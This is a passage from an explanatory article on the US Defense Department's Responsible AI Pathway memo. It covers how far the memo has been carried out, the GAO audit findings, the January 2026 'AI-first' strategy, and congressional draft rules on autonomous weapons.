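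Most of the experts who spoke to DefenseScoop still favoured the Pathway. Allen called it "the right next step" and said that even its modest-looking tasks were ambitious for an organisation of millions of people. But several of those who praised it were close to the work. Allen had come from the JAIC, and Spirk had helped set up the CDAO. Crider's firm advises government on AI, as does the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, whose AI chief also welcomed the plan. Lamberth, who had followed the subject from outside, liked the clearer division of work among offices but wanted to see how the services would change the way they develop and buy AI.

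### The British and NATO approaches

NATO had also adopted an AI strategy, in October 2021, with six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These closely resemble DoD's five, except that NATO made lawfulness a separate principle. According to Army Technology, the analyst Simona Soare wrote that some allies found the principles too general, while others feared that too much attention to norms would give rivals an advantage. DoD's 64 tasks partly addressed the first concern, and its argument about trust was aimed at the second.

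Britain published its own policy on 15 June 2022, a week before the Pathway, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). Like the Pentagon, British officials declined to rule out ideas at the design stage and wanted ethics to help adoption. They argued that early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) compares AI to electricity, whose risks engineers deal with through design and maintenance.

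But the British policy was firmer about weapons. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This could mean live supervision or only setting the system's limits in advance, since a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. The phrase leaves about as much room for interpretation as the "appropriate" human judgment in DoD's directive. Still, Britain put the requirement in the same document as its AI ethics, whereas DoD left the matter to a separate directive that it was about to revise.

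Britain's defence ministry also had a standing AI Ethics Advisory Panel of outside experts in computer science, AI ethics and military ethics, and a named senior official responsible for AI policy. DoD had consulted outsiders on its principles, but the RAI Working Council consisted of its own staff. The British panel could only advise and, like the council, could not stop a system.

Below that level the two designs were similar. Each major budget-holding organisation in the British ministry was to have an officer accountable for AI ethics, much like DoD's component leads. In a later report, the UK Ministry of Defence describes these officers as responsible for having the right policies and ways to escalate concerns. In June 2022 DoD had the more detailed plan, with numbered tasks and an office assigned to each. Britain did not issue a fuller directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936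 Part 1* (2024), until November 2024, and officials were still preparing additional practical guidance for the teams that had to follow it.

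## How much was carried out, and does the memo still apply?

By April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, DoD had finished 35 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which cites an audit that GAO published on 14 October. The figure comes from the CDAO's own records and gives every task equal weight, so naming the components' RAI leads, one of the first tasks, counts as much as creating a testing framework for the whole department.

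### What DoD produced

The most binding product is the January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway. For those weapons, the revision also partly settled whether DoD needed a procedure for checking them against the principles (line 1.4.1), because senior officials already had to review some of them.

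The RAI Toolkit followed in November 2023. It falls under the lifecycle tenet, where line 3.1.1 called for an acquisition toolkit, but both developers and buyers can use this one. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out a six-step assessment called SHIELD and lists more than 70 tools for reducing risks, most of them open-source software from industry. In CDAO's announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), officials described the process as voluntary.

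The CDAO later added a toolkit for generative AI, the kind of model that writes text or makes images. Hicks signed the Pathway five months before ChatGPT was released, and this second toolkit extends the same task to systems that became popular only afterward.

In February 2023, the State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments have joined. The declaration served the ecosystem tenet's tasks on international engagement. It repeats much of DoD's language on well-defined uses and on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding.

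### Ten systems out of 378

Senators had asked for the GAO audit in a report on the 2025 defence authorisation bill. GAO surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI use case, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

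DoD had counted 378 use cases by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. GAO's ten cases are less than 3 percent of that count, and GAO cautioned that they cannot show how common its findings are across DoD.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to start them |
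| Requirements that matched the RAI tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |

The components did best on governance, where all ten had taken at least one step. The results look worst on requirements, and good requirements are harder to produce than committees. Four of the ten teams had written no requirements that matched the tenets. Their systems may still be sound, since a requirement to find 90 percent of tanks in snow, for example, serves the reliable principle whether or not anyone has connected it with RAI. But a team that left monitoring or documentation out of its requirements may not get it.

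Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems' outputs after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is a partial excuse, since a team can leave the details of monitoring for later, but monitoring is harder to add to a finished product.

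Six teams had found risks in using their systems in the field. This isn't necessarily alarming, because Hicks had asked them to look for risks. The four that had found none may have safer systems, or they may not have looked very hard.

GAO asked officials what they had done, and their answers are decent evidence about DoD's procedures but don't measure how well its systems perform. A team with an oversight body could still field a bad system. To learn how often a targeting aid mistakes a tractor for a tank, an auditor would need test results or records of incidents.

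### Three people and a council without a charter

Officials told GAO that they could apply RAI better if they had more access to people who knew the guidance. In 2023, the CDAO's RAI Division received authority to hire ten people, but as of February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, about one person for every 126 reported use cases.

The RAI Working Council was the other place to take a problem, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been too busy to organise meetings because it was writing guidance for generative AI and contributing to government-wide work on AI risk. Those were reasonable uses of its time, but a council of senior representatives from across the Pentagon should not depend so heavily on one small office that it stops meeting when that office is busy. Officials at four components said collaboration could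 have helped with difficulties they had during the gap.

The council has met again since then, though still without a charter to fix its duties or how often it should meet.

In August 2025 DoD also made the CDAO, the office above the division, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. One official could now oversee a system from the laboratory to the field, which was a possible advantage. But the CDAO no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary, who was best placed to settle a dispute between, say, the Army and the budget office.

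CDAO officials thought the RAI Division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during the restructuring. The division's three people are the only ones in DoD whose main job is RAI, but two other CDAO branches do some related work. The Policy Branch runs "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. Another branch plans to collect lessons from RAI tools across DoD.

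In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that delays in issuing the CDAO's founding documents had left its role unclear to the rest of DoD. By the time of the GAO audit, however, a formal directive had given the CDAO the main policy oversight of AI.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR. That was only eight days after GAO made them, too soon to fault DoD. It is more significant that DoD did not answer when NPR asked when it planned to act, and that GAO suggested Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

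### The January 2026 strategy

DoD changed what it meant by Responsible AI after GAO had finished its survey. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as DoD now calls itself. He ordered DoD to become an "AI-first" force and started seven leading projects, including AI agents for battle management and a service that offers commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

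Hegseth addressed responsible AI in one paragraph near the end of the document, under a heading that calls for less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred DoD from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and required it to use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications.

He then gave three orders. Within 90 days, by 9 April, the CDAO had to set benchmarks for model objectivity and make them a primary criterion in buying AI. Within 180 days, by 8 July, the under secretary for acquisition had to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The third order, which has no deadline, requires the CDAO to bring all of DoD's existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

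The old and new meanings of Responsible AI barely overlap. The new one requires objectivity, which concerns the content of a model's answers, and "any lawful use", which concerns the terms on which a company sells it. Neither requirement covers who is responsible for a system, whether anyone has tested it for the job or how to switch it off, so a model could meet both and still fail at a task such as finding tanks in snow.

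The equitable principle is the most at risk of the five. Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in DoD, but he did not mention the principle, which covers unintended bias of any kind. A program could still correct skewed promotion records under the new strategy, though its staff might reasonably wonder whether their superiors would approve.

Hegseth named neither the Hicks memo nor the 2020 principles. He did cite *Creating Data Advantage*, another memo that Hicks signed in May 2021, and told DoD components to comply with it within 30 days. So he was willing to enforce his predecessors' instructions when they helped him move faster.

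The rest of the strategy may affect RAI more than the paragraph that names it. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fielding AI, alongside contracting, hiring and security approvals. He told the research under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The five principles, the six tenets, the Pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all non-statutory, and the strategy does not exempt any of them from waiver. The CDAO, the office responsible for RAI, now reports to the same under secretary, so it would have to defend its rules against its own superior's board.

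Hegseth also wanted suppliers' newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing in realistic conditions, and each new model makes earlier test results less useful. The leading projects report every month on how fast they deploy. DoD will decide future funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission, the second of which is the better guide to whether the system works.

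Some of Hicks's ideas survive without the "responsible AI" label. Hegseth asked for continuous field experiments, with operator feedback "within days not years", which is similar to the user feedback Hicks wanted in her testing framework. That pace would be an improvement on the earlier effort, in which a council did not meet for months.

### The argument over speed

The Department of War strategy rests on Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. He reasons that military AI is a race, commercial models improve every few months, and a force using last year's models gives up an advantage. In a speech at SpaceX that January, he called staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years "unacceptable".

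He had a point about the committees. DoD took thirteen months to turn the Hicks memo into a plan, and nearly half of that plan was still unfinished four years later. Slow procedures don't make anyone safer if the staff meant to run them haven't been hired.

Hegseth applied the comparison too broadly. It is persuasive for software that drafts routine letters, because a clerk can correct a mistake and delay has drawbacks. It is much less persuasive for software that picks targets, where a mistake can kill the wrong people before anyone notices. The Pathway had tried to address this difference by calling for more care where the stakes were higher. Hegseth asked for wartime risk-taking across DoD and did not say where it should stop.

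NPR noted that many AI researchers and international organisations want strict rules for AI in weapons. They fear that unpredictable systems under little human control could endanger soldiers and civilians and quickly escalate a war. This argument will not persuade someone who believes a slower military would lose the war.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows whether a system works as intended and teaches operators its limits. If he is right, cutting tests to save time often does more harm than good, since the troops find the faults instead. His claim does not cover every case, because a commander may sometimes be better off with a half-tested tool today than a proven one next year. To make that choice sensibly, though, she needs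 to know how well the tool has been tested.

The "any lawful use" policy has led to a court case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that DoD would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. DoD refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court had upheld the designation by October 2026, when The Next Web reported on the case.

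### Is the memo still in force?

DoD does not appear to have rescinded the Hicks memo, the principles or the Pathway. In September 2026 its website still had CDAO's *Responsible AI* page, which links to the principles and the Pathway. On that page, DoD says it develops and deploys only AI that is aligned with the principles. The GAO survey gives some reason to doubt this in practice, but it is still DoD's stated position. GAO also treated the Pathway as current guidance, and DoD agreed to fix the council and the staffing, which suggests it had not abandoned the policy.

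Hegseth's strategy contains no statement that it replaces the Hicks memo. DoD has replaced policies openly before. GAO recorded that the department's 2023 data and AI strategy superseded its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy.

Much of the memo no longer applies, however, because its deadlines all fell in 2021. The statement that the principles cover all DoD AI can still apply, as can the six tenets and the council. Czyz told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction", though DoD had signalled that its staff should follow it. Where the memo conflicts with the January strategy, the strategy prevails, because a secretary outranks a deputy secretary. Hegseth's order to align existing guidance is broad enough to let the CDAO rewrite the Pathway.

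The principles and the Pathway are harder to drop for autonomous weapons because they are part of Directive 3000.09, which is formal policy. DoD would have to amend the directive to remove them, or have the Barrier Removal Board waive them for a particular weapon.

Purchasing guidance dated 20 October 2026 adds to the January strategy and does not seem to affect the memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that help contracting staff require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The guidance carries out a 2025 executive order by President Trump. Suppliers must give DoD enough information to judge whether a model complies, but DoD components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

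Hicks would have agreed with the order's demand that models acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. But the White House's rules are mandatory and the RAI Toolkit is voluntary, so a contracting officer in late 2026 must ask whether a chatbot is politically neutral but does not have to work through the toolkit's questions about whether it is reliable.

### Action in Congress

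Congress could write some of the same ideas into law, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

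The draft would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law. It also repeats the directive's phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment", but goes on to list what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop it;
- fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge of it;
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

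This would be more useful to an engineer than anything in the principles, because the senators spell out some of what "appropriate" must include. They would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help an auditor answer the safety question that GAO could not answer from its survey.

The committee urged DoD to "maximize uses" of military AI, and the only use the draft would ban outright is letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not turn the Hicks memo into law, because its rules centre on the use of force and leave out most of the business software that the memo covers.

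It was still a committee draft, and so not binding, when the Arms Control Association described it that summer. The committee also wants DoD's operational testing office to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.
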